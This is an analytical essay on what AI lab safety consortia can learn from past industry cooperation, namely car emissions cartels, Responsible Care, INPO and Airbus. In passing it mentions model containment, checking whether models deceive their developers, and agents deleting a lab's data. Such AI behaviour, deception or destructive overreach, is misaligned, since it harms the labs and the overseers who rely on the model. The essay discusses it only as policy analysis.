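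States and cities brought their own suits, with more specific allegations. They contended that the companies could have fitted crankcase ventilation, which controls fumes that leak past the pistons, from the 1960 model year. The companies added it to the 1961 models in California and the 1963 models in the rest of the country. The plaintiffs also alleged that a closed version was possible from the 1961 model year but did not reach the whole country until the 1968 models.

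The judge in those suits, Manuel Real, assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed on some delay. The plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. Real called the results of the joint programme "less than spectacular" and wrote that some companies had often used the agreement for selfish aims. But he dismissed the suits in 1973 because he thought the smog came from companies competing freely to sell polluting cars. An appeals court upheld the dismissal. Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) explains that the plaintiffs wanted the companies to fit controls to cars already on the road, and antitrust law offers no such remedy for environmental harm. Antitrust law could still end an agreement to go slowly.

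Real's reasoning also raises doubt about how much the agreement mattered. If few drivers in the 1950s would pay for cleaner exhaust, there was little competition to suppress, and carmakers working separately might have been just as slow. Real thought the poor results gave some support to the theory that industry works hard on such problems only when the government supplies a profit motive. The plaintiffs said that after the decree the carmakers were "competing like crazy", but federal standards for 1970 models came in at the same time, so the decree may explain only part of that competition.

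The original decree barred the companies from exchanging confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The decree that replaced it in 1982 permitted lawful joint research but banned agreements to delay installing emission controls or to restrict when a company could install them. The companies had to license their old shared patents to anyone, royalty-free, and report to the Justice Department any new agreements that covered future patents or restricted publicity. They could submit joint statements to regulators but could not agree to refrain from submitting separate ones, so a carmaker that thought a stricter standard was feasible could still tell the government.

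### A limit on cleaning diesel exhaust

The German case concerned selective catalytic reduction, which removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. The driver has to refill the AdBlue tank from time to time. A car that uses more of the liquid can clean its exhaust better under some driving conditions, but it needs either a larger tank or more frequent refills:

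distance between refills = tank size / AdBlue used per kilometre

An agreement on tank size and range implies a limit on average AdBlue use. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), an official Polish-language summary of the decision, records that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres. They thought this meant tanks of 8 to 10 litres for most carmakers, assuming that a car used 0.8 to 1.0 litre per 1,000 kilometres. If a carmaker with a 10-litre tank had chosen to use 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres, its customers would have had to refill after about 6,700 kilometres.

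The companies also signalled to each other that they would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. They kept coordinating until 1 October 2014, when they acknowledged that they could not agree on a uniform tank. Small tanks left more room in the car and reduced weight, fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions. Any of the companies could lawfully have chosen one on its own for those reasons.

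EU law expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. The Commission treated the carmakers' agreement as a restriction "by object", a type of agreement so likely to harm competition that the Commission does not have to prove it had any effect. Exhaust cleaning counted as an area of competition because carmakers advertised their environmental performance and their internal documents showed that they thought refilling the cleaning fluid mattered to customers, according to *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, an analysis by the law firm Portolano Cavallo.

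The companies would have broken antitrust law even if their cars met the legal minimum, because they had agreed not to compete on doing better. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met that minimum, according to its press release, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*. The Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated the use of illegal devices to cheat emissions tests. Two years later, ICCT's *Open letter to all European Market Surveillance Authorities* (2023) warned that many diesel cars from this period still emitted high levels of nitrogen oxides on the road.

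The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, a total of €875 million. Its formula first set each company's fine at about one year's European sales of diesel cars with the technology. The Commission then cut the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. Daimler avoided its entire fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

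### The carmakers' defence

All the companies acknowledged their part in the cartel, but BMW and Volkswagen disputed that it had done any harm. Rebstock's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* reports BMW's account that the companies were trying to get the petroleum industry to build a convenient refilling network and had openly told it so. BMW also said that the talks had no influence on its products and that most of its cars had two AdBlue tanks. In a statement quoted by WhichCar, Volkswagen said that the actual tank sizes and ranges were two to three times larger than those discussed. It objected that the Commission was punishing technical cooperation for the first time and should have given the industry clearer guidance.

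The Commission accepted that the tanks had stayed much larger than planned, which is good evidence that the agreement on tank size failed but weaker evidence that the cars were as clean as they would have been without the talks. Carmakers can use a larger tank to clean the exhaust better or to make refills less frequent. BMW says it enlarged its tanks because the refilling network would not be ready, which is a reason to make refills less frequent. It also says it combined several cleaning systems and achieved excellent results on the road. Nobody has established how much extra pollution the talks caused, if any.

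According to BMW, the Commission had at first also accused the companies of jointly developing software to restrict AdBlue dosing and of delaying particle filters for petrol cars. It dropped both charges, the second for lack of evidence.

### Minimums and maximums

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also sent a letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) listing eight kinds of cooperation between the same companies that it saw no reason to act against. The table groups some of them and adds analogous AI arrangements, which a court might treat differently.

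| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone | Similar arrangement for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set the doses for its own cars | Shared monitoring software, with each lab setting its own alarm levels |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more | Common safety tests that any lab may exceed |
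| Focused joint research on one type of exhaust cleaning | Each company could develop and sell other types | A joint project on one method of control, with others left open |
| Planned a refilling network | They shared expected demand only as anonymous totals | Pooled statistics on incidents |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They could not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market | Joint proposals for regulation |

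The carmakers could agree on a minimum as long as each stayed free to do better. But a minimum can become a maximum if the members tell each other they don't intend to exceed it. AI labs that adopt a common safety test would run this risk if they discussed how much further each planned to go.

### When cooperation lowers safety

How an agreement affects safety depends on what a company gains by being safer than its rivals. As in the models of joint research, members deciding together ignore profit that one takes from another but count the protection that each gives the rest. If a unit of safety work wins a company profit *t* from the other members and gives each of the *n* members protection worth *h*, it is worth *t* + *h* to a company deciding alone and *nh* to the group. An agreement therefore weakens the incentive when

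*t* > (*n* − 1)*h*

and strengthens it when *t* is smaller than that.

Suppose three labs are each considering two safety measures that cost 8 apiece. Making a model more reliable gains a lab 10 by drawing customers from its rivals, and gives each of the three labs protection worth 1. Containing models during training attracts no customers but gives each lab protection worth 4. A lab deciding alone invests in reliability, which is worth 11 to it, and neglects containment, which is worth only 4. If the labs decide together, the gain of 10 cancels out because it comes from the other labs. Reliability is then worth 3 in total and containment 12, so they invest only in containment, though the public would probably want both.

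Reliability is the clearest example of a safety property that buyers reward. If an AI agent keeps making mistakes in a company's accounts, the company will notice and can switch to another lab's agent. If labs agreed on how reliable a model needs to be, they would lose much of their reason to improve reliability.

Misuse filters are harder to classify. When a filter stops a criminal from using a model to plan a cyberattack, most of the people it protects are not the lab's customers. A crude filter also drives customers away by blocking legitimate requests. In that case *t* is negative, and labs may each keep their filters weak for fear of losing business to a laxer rival. An agreed minimum would help prevent this. But an accurate filter, which stops criminals without annoying anyone else, can win customers. If every lab agreed to use the same filter, none would gain much by building a more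 accurate one.

Customers can't see some safety work, so they reward it very little. They rarely know how well a lab contains its models during training, or how hard it has looked for signs that a model deceives its own developers. Job candidates may know more, and Amodei's account of recruiting suggests that some of them choose the more careful lab. Still, *t* is probably small for most of this work, so a joint budget is more likely to raise spending on it than to lower it.

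Regulation can change which safety work is rewarded. If a government let labs release a model as soon as they could show it was properly contained, better containment would bring earlier sales. Labs would then have a reason to compete on containment. They would also have a reason to agree not to, because once one lab proved that a stronger safeguard worked, the government might require it of everyone, as could have happened if a carmaker had announced a working pollution control. A consortium's members could guard against such an agreement by keeping the right to publish their own safety results and to speak to regulators separately. The 1955 agreement and the carmakers' united front had denied individual carmakers these rights.

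## Joint safety programmes in the chemical and nuclear power industries

American chemical companies and nuclear power companies each set up a joint safety programme after a disaster damaged their whole industry. Researchers have compared pollution and accidents at chemical plants inside and outside the chemical programme. Nobody has measured safety this directly for the carmakers' agreements. The nuclear programme is much stricter, but every American operator joined it, so its effect is harder to measure.

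### Why one company's accident hurts the others

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that after a major crisis in the industry, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies than before.

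A company deciding alone ignores the harm that an accident at its plant would do to other companies. For example, if an accident would cost the plant's owner $500 million and each of 20 other companies $100 million, a measure that lowers the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $5 million a year to the owner and $25 million to the industry as a whole. If the measure costs $10 million a year, the owner won't buy it, although the industry would gain if every company did. A joint programme could require the measure, but each company would still be tempted to free-ride.

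Barnett and King also found that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the industry created a joint programme. Plants may have become safer, or outsiders may have become more willing to treat an accident as one company's fault. If the second explanation is right, the programme protected the companies' reputations without protecting the people near their plants. King and Lenox see a general weakness in such programmes, because a trade association can help its members simply by improving the public's opinion of them. Fishermen who share a fishery, by contrast, gain nothing by convincing the public that there are plenty of fish.

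### A code without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices for pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and other matters. The codes set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much. King and Lenox note that it could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

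Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. Nobody outside the company had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can go in punishing each other.

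Members can free-ride on such a programme in two ways. A careless company can join to look like the careful ones, which economists call adverse selection. Once inside, it can sign the reports without doing the work, which they call moral hazard. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that firms outside an association also enjoy many of its collective benefits, such as its lobbying.

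Supporters of Responsible Care thought informal pressure would be enough. At regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed their counterparts from lagging ones to improve. Members also exchanged advice on methods that had worked, some of which saved money.

### More pollution, fewer accidents

King and Lenox tested this with data on 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Plants had to report their emissions to the federal government whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant with others of its size that made similar products.

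The companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also polluted more than comparable companies, as adverse selection would predict. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by less than 2. Members' emissions improved by 0.045 a year less than those of similar plants, on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8.

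That gap is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. Too few firms joined or left during the period for a precise estimate. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. Or the programme may have mainly improved the performance of non-members, because activists and regulators turned their attention to them. King and Lenox are more confident that members did not improve faster than non-members.

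A company that expects trouble with its pollution may join Responsible Care to shield itself from criticism, so a simple comparison of members with non-members can wrongly attribute members' existing problems to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using the circumstances of each company's other plants to predict membership. For instance, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but the pressure should not directly change emissions from its plant in Louisiana. Researchers can use differences in membership that arise this way to estimate the effect of membership on emissions.

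They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to between three and four years of that decline. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a smaller sample and found no reduction in pollution per employee on average, with increases of 7 to 9 percent in only some tests.

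The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates, from accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years, that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 percent. The fall was 85.9 percent for accidents that involved chemical processes or violations related to the programme's codes.

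These percentages should be treated with caution. The slides for the talk *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) show that member plants had more accidents than non-member plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The data included only 304 accidents, and an accident counted only if it killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The statistical model's estimated fall of 2.99 implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents.

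A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, equal to a little under 30 percent of members' actual accident rate. Even this reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between pollution and accidents by what each costs a company. Preventing an accident spares a company damage to its plant, legal claims and higher insurance premiums. Much of the work of prevention is getting senior managers to pay attention and correct mistakes, which signed reports, self-audits and pressure from other chief executives can encourage. Workers cooperate because accidents could hurt them. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company might gain nothing by emitting less of the chemicals that the law did not restrict.

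If this explanation is right, a consortium of AI labs that relied on signed promises would be best at preventing accidents that hurt the labs themselves. For example, it might get each lab to stop its agents from deleting the lab's own data. It would be worse at getting labs to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people, especially if membership also made regulators and journalists less suspicious of the labs.

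### What outside auditors changed

By 2002, laws covered 75 percent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 percent in 1988, so following the codes no longer distinguished a company much. The association therefore redesigned the programme. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new system, which required every member to hire an accredited auditing firm to inspect its headquarters and some of its plants. The system began in 2005, members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007, and they have to renew their certificates every three years.

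King and Lenox had similarly recommended that "informed outsiders" check companies' performance and impose penalties. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a government report credited their research with a direct role in improving the programme.

Studies have not found that the improvement reduced emissions or accidents. In the published version of their paper, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

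One likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing goals but do not require it to reach any particular level of emissions or safety. A company with modest goals and well-kept records can pass. Audits of AI labs could fail in the same way if auditors only confirmed that a lab had a safety framework and followed its own procedures, without testing whether its models were dangerous.

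### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and damaged its fuel. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

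Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. The 22 members pay most of its budget of about $110 million, an average of roughly $5 million each. Dues depend on how many sites and reactors a company has, so a company can't pay less because it cares less about safety. Members also lend INPO experienced employees for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected another 650 people from the industry to help with short assignments in 2025.

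A team of INPO staff and employees of other plants inspects each plant about every two years. The team watches people work and compares what it sees with standards in 15 areas, many of them stricter than the law. The company receives a written report and an overall numerical rating, and the team briefs the chief executive in person. INPO later checks whether the company has fixed the problems.

Between visits, INPO analyses data from every plant for signs of decline and gives the weakest plants the most attention. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in an interview (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*) that just under 70 percent of plants were in the category that needs the least attention. INPO wants to raise this share to 90 percent by 2030.

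INPO keeps the inspection reports from the public and from other power companies because it believes plant employees would say less to inspectors if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Companies can still compare their operating data with the rest of the industry's, and INPO sends all of them warnings about equipment failures and mistakes that could happen at other plants.

If a company ignores INPO's inspectors, INPO's chief executive speaks first to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership. Poor inspection results also raise a company's insurance costs. Companies insured by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry's companies own collectively, have told INPO to give the insurer their inspection reports, and the insurer checks them for problems that could affect whether it will cover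 a plant.

INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that the company does not report. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. In one, the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book about INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

In 1991 the US General Accounting Office found no evidence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in place of its own inspections. It did find that the NRC had sometimes not issued a warning because INPO had already sent one.

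### How much safer has INPO made the plants?

INPO reports that American reactors now run at a median of more than 93 percent of capacity, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near their lowest ever. The industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes (2010) calls plants "demonstrably safer" than before INPO, but acknowledges a 2002 near-miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, more than twenty years after INPO began. Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

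The industry's own accounts do not always agree. INPO aims by 2030 to halve the number of events that could lead to serious trouble. Its chapter, written in January 2025, says this is "proving to be challenging". A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its target every year.

This evidence does not separate INPO's effect from everything else that changed after Three Mile Island. The NRC continued to inspect plants and enforce its rules throughout. Researchers compared members with non-members in the chemical industry, but they cannot do the same for American nuclear plants because every operator joined INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem in their working paper as one reason they studied Responsible Care instead.

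Changes of ownership complicate the record further. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would compromise safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with those at the others and found that safety improved after the sales. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), more cautiously describes safety as no worse and possibly better.

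A company can't sell electricity from a reactor that has shut down after a safety incident, so in a competitive market it has a strong reason to avoid incidents. A utility with regulated prices may care less, because its profit depends more on how much it has invested than on how well it runs its plants. Benson (2019) reports in *Unbundling the Atom* that Davis and Wolfram found large increases in how fully independent companies used their reactors.

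The operators of both groups of reactors in Hausman's study belonged to INPO and had to obey the NRC, so neither body can easily explain the difference between the groups. Some of the industry's improvement since the late 1990s may therefore be due to the new owners. Her finding also weakens the assumption that competition always reduces safety, although it cannot show what the new owners would have done without inspections. The same incentive would mainly lead AI labs to prevent faults that immediately lose them revenue, such as one that forces a lab to take a model offline.

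### The two programmes compared

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care since 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The company itself | Accredited auditors, at least every three years | INPO staff and employees of other plants, about every two years |
| What they assess | Progress in adopting the codes | Whether the company has a working management system | How well the plant performs against detailed standards |
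| Who sees the results | The association | The association learns whether the company is certified; members also publish environmental data | The company's executives, INPO and the insurer |
| What a laggard can lose | Standing among other executives; membership in theory | Its certificate and possibly its membership | Cheaper insurance, its board's confidence and its membership |
| State regulator | Environmental and workplace safety agencies, which do not enforce the codes | The same | The NRC, which can close a plant |

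Executives from member companies sit on the boards of both the chemical and nuclear bodies, so industry control alone does not explain why INPO is stricter. INPO's inspectors can judge performance directly, and its members have much more to lose. King argues that successful programmes usually have impartial checks and an outside threat from government or campaign groups. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for the oil industry. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

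Nobody knows which of INPO's features matter most, because the industry has had most of them together for decades. So someone designing an AI consortium could not safely copy the confidential inspections and leave out the insurance or the regulator. Confidentiality in particular may depend on the other features, because if customers and the public never see a lab's rating, the pressure to improve has to come from someone who sees it and can penalise the lab for a bad one.

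Peer inspection may also be harder to arrange among AI labs than among power companies. When INPO began, regulation limited competition between utilities, so inspectors from other companies seldom worked for a competitor. Utilities kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete, but most of it is about how to run and maintain similar equipment. Companies now developing new kinds of reactor are warier of sharing. Place told Gallier that they want to protect their designs, and that INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them. AI labs guard their training methods, so they are more like these developers than like the utilities.

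## Airbus: national partners building one aircraft

The European firms that founded Airbus in 1970 built one product together, with each firm making part of every aircraft. This is closer to AI labs jointly developing a single frontier model than the joint safety programmes of chemical and nuclear companies, which each ran their own plants. Some proposals for a joint AI project cite Airbus as a precedent.

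American companies dominated the airliner market in the 1960s, and no European firm could afford to develop a large airliner alone. European firms formed Airbus Industrie as a *groupement d'intérêt économique*, a kind of French partnership whose members remain separate companies. According to the academic history *Introduction. Birth and Affirmation of the Airbus Group (1960s-1980s)*, the central organisation sold the aircraft and coordinated the work. In 1994, 60 percent of its staff had commercial jobs. *Rapport d'information sur la situation d'EADS et ses perspectives d'évolution* (Le Grand and Ries, 2007), a French Senate inquiry, explains that the partners made the parts in their own factories and invoiced the consortium for them.

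### Owners who were also suppliers

Workshare, the portion of the work reserved for each partner, followed national lines. The table uses the 1979 ownership shares given in the encyclopedia entry *G.I.E. Airbus Industrie*. The table's last column is based on the assumption that the partners divided profits and losses in proportion to those shares.

| Partner | Main parts | Share | Joint benefit needed to justify $1 of unbilled work |
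|---|---|---|---|
| Aérospatiale (France) | Cockpit, centre fuselage | 37.9% | $2.64 |
| Deutsche Airbus (West Germany) | Most of the fuselage, vertical tail | 37.9% | $2.64 |
| British Aerospace | Wings | 20% | $5.00 |
| CASA (Spain) | Horizontal tail | 4.2% | $23.80 |

A partner earned money from the price of its parts and from its share of the consortium's profits, which gave it a reason to overcharge and to skip extra checks. If Deutsche Airbus raised its price by $1 million, it gained $1 million as a supplier and lost $379,000 as an owner, for a net gain of $621,000. If it spent $1 million of its own money on extra checks that saved the consortium $2 million in repairs, it got back only $758,000.

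A partner could have billed the others for the checks, but the others would have had trouble judging whether the bill was fair, because Airbus Industrie did not have to publish accounts and its members used different accounting methods. Outsiders in the 1980s guessed that it had lost between $7 billion and $10 billion. An executive at Boeing, a rival, said that the partners "aren't just hiding numbers; they don't know them". If that was true, nobody could have said what they spent on safety either. AI labs that contributed staff and computing power instead of money, much as ITER's members contribute parts, would need common accounts from the start to avoid this problem.

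### Quick to design, slow to reorganise

Airbus nevertheless made some bold decisions early on. Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* (2025) credits its strong central leadership, above all Roger Béteille, who ran the programme for its first aircraft, the A300. When Air France and Lufthansa wanted a smaller aircraft than the planned 300-seater, Béteille shrank the design. When Rolls-Royce quoted too high a price for its engines, he ordered a secret redesign around American ones, according to EBSCO. The British government pulled out, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed and built the wings. The A300 first flew in October 1972, ahead of schedule.

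Other European consortia did worse than Airbus. Unidata, a computer consortium of French, Dutch and German firms, collapsed within two years as its members pushed rival designs. The economist David Mowery argues in the National Research Council's *International Friction and Cooperation in High-Technology Development and Trade* (1997) that Airbus's managers had far more autonomy from governments than those of Concorde, the Franco-British supersonic airliner. Airbus's partners also fought less over jobs than the members of research programmes run by the European Union.

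Airbus's voting rules may have helped. An Airbus official recalled that nothing could happen on Concorde without unanimous agreement, whereas at Airbus the partners "had to be unanimous to stop us". Such a rule keeps a project moving when one member loses confidence, but it would be a poor rule for a dangerous AI model because it leaves the decision to the least cautious member.

Changing Airbus itself took much longer. A British minister told Parliament that ministers from the partner countries had asked in April 1988 for a new management organisation before the end of that year (Hansard, 1988). Airbus did not become a single company until 2001, though the 1988 reform may not have been meant to go that far. Aérospatiale stalled talks on forming a single company in the late 1990s because it feared that the British and German partners would merge and control 57.9 percent of Airbus, according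 to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia's history of Airbus.

The French, German and Spanish partners merged in July 2000 to form EADS, which owned 80 percent of Airbus. Britain's BAE Systems kept the other 20 percent until 2006, along with a veto over all strategic decisions (Energy Daily). The new company did little to rationalise its factories. Le Grand and Ries found that work was still divided more by regional and political bargaining than by industrial logic.

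EADS also had two chairmen and two chief executives, with one French and one German in each pair. The French and German sides each chose five of the eleven directors, and Spain chose the other. Decisions needed seven votes, so the French or the German directors could block any decision, even if the Spanish director sided against them. The head of Airbus reported to the chief executive from the other country, according to a 2008 American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. It took the German chancellor and the French president to end this system in July 2007, when EADS moved to one chairman and one chief executive.

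### The A380's wiring

The problems caused by the divisions became clear with the A380, a double-decker for 555 passengers and the new company's first big project. Its French and British engineers used version 5 of the design program Catia, while the German and Spanish engineers used version 4. Shelley explains in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that engineers in Hamburg therefore could not add their wiring changes to the shared 3D model of the aircraft in France.

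Each A380 contained about 530 kilometres of wiring, with 100,000 wires and 40,300 connectors. When fuselage sections from Hamburg reached the assembly plant in Toulouse, the wiring did not match the other parts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Airbus Hit Hard by A380 Setback*, Airbus's chief executive, Christian Streiff, said that installing the wiring took nearly six months per aircraft instead of two. Airbus flew assembled aircraft back to Hamburg, where workers tore out the wires and replaced them by hand. According to Le Grand and Ries, 26 aircraft needed this rewiring.

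The senators also list the delivery schedules that Airbus gave at different dates:

| Schedule | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | Total by end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 28 | 32 | 29 | 109 |
| June 2005 | 2 | 29 | 39 | 45 | 115 |
| June 2006 | 0 | 13 | 27 | 43 | 83 |
| October 2006 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 25 | 39 |

In June 2005, Airbus already knew about problems with the wiring but promised more aircraft by 2009 than it had originally. Sixteen months later, it cut that number by two thirds. Deliveries ran about two years late on average, and Airbus changed the schedule again in May 2008. Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* (2006) reports that the company expected to lose $6 billion in cash flow by 2010 and would have to sell 420 aircraft instead of 250 to break even.

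### How much to blame on divided control

Some of this would probably not have happened in an undivided company. Four governments were helping to pay for new aircraft and wanted work in return, so Hamburg, which had never assembled fuselage sections for a wide-body aircraft, got that job on the most complicated aircraft Airbus had ever built. Managers also saw the danger of using separate design software. Noël Forgeard, who ran Airbus until 2005, asked engineers in every country to use one system, according to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006). If *Airbus*, a case note by the consultancy Calleam, is right, the German designers resisted and managers let the matter drop to keep the project moving.

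Other causes could have affected any manufacturer. Early customers wanted very different cabins, which multiplied the wiring layouts, and the lightweight aluminium wires were bulkier than copper ones. In 2006, Kingsley-Jones blamed an over-ambitious timetable and the attempt to increase production while still developing the aircraft. In 1997, a new production system left half-finished aircraft all over Boeing's Seattle hangars, although Boeing had no national partners to placate.

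The reason Airbus noticed so late is less clear. Forgeard told the senators that the Hamburg teams had not checked their drawings against the overall design, and that nobody found the fault until the parts reached Toulouse. Management then underestimated the problem. Arnaud Lagardère, one of the EADS chairmen, replied that Forgeard had been too busy lobbying for the job of Philippe Camus, the French co-chief executive, to pay attention to the A380. Both men had an interest in blaming someone else. If Lagardère is right, the damaging rivalry was between two French executives, and companies of every kind have rivalries like that.

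Le Grand and Ries conclude that governance was far from the only cause, since other EADS programmes under the same management had no such trouble. But they think the structure was too weak to correct mistakes in time on such a complex project. The comparison with Boeing supports this view. Boeing dismissed the head of its airliner business within four months, and a successor quickly restored order. At Airbus, Streiff resigned in October 2006 because he could not carry out his recovery plan without taking it through the EADS board. EADS then had to delay naming a French chief operating officer until it could find a senior German to balance him.

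AI labs in a joint project could have the same problem if each kept its own software for training and monitoring models. One lab's monitoring tools might not be able to read another's records of what an agent had done. The labs might also take longer than Airbus to notice the problem, because a missed danger can stay hidden, unlike a wire that doesn't fit.

### The A400M and the crash at Seville

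Airbus's military transport, the A400M, had several governments as customers, each with its own requirements and industry to protect. In 2003, after European governments had pressed for a European engine, Airbus chose one from Europrop, a consortium of British, French, German and Spanish firms, over a bid from Pratt & Whitney Canada. The aircraft came years late. A British parliamentary committee said the delays to Britain's 25 aircraft might be severe enough to justify withdrawing from the programme (FlightGlobal's *UK should consider A400M withdrawal, report says*). *Enders' Game* (Hasik, 2014) recounts that Tom Enders, by then the group's chief executive, called the programme a "horror" and resolved never to enter another like it.

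On 9 May 2015 an A400M crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four of its six crew. Spanish military investigators found that three of the four engines had frozen at one power setting after lift-off and stopped responding to the pilots (Airforce Technology). People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that a file had been accidentally wiped from the computers controlling those engines (AirLive's *Airbus transport #A400M crash caused by “wipe” of critical engine control data* (2015)). The file held the calibration data that the computers needed to interpret each engine's torque, or turning force.

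Airbus's head of strategy called the fault a serious quality problem in final assembly, not a bug in the engine software (Fortune (2015)). Airbus also said the fault was confined to that one aircraft. But the investigators' confidential findings, which later leaked, indicated that both Airbus and European safety specialists had known of the software's vulnerability before the crash (Computing's *Airbus knew of software problems that caused fatal A400M plane crash*).

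The findings don't connect the crash with the politics behind the engine, and nobody has shown that the number of governments or engine makers caused it. Workers at Airbus lost the data while installing software, which could happen at a company with one owner and one customer. The investigators also described poor coordination and misjudgement, and a programme with many parties creates more opportunities for both.

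### Boeing in a hurry

A single company under competition can do worse. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's short-haul jet. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and were mounted differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down, and let it act on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people on board.

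*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, found that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. It concluded that Boeing had endangered passengers in several instances by trying to cut costs, stay on schedule and avoid slowing the production line. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that this finding rests partly on a newspaper article.

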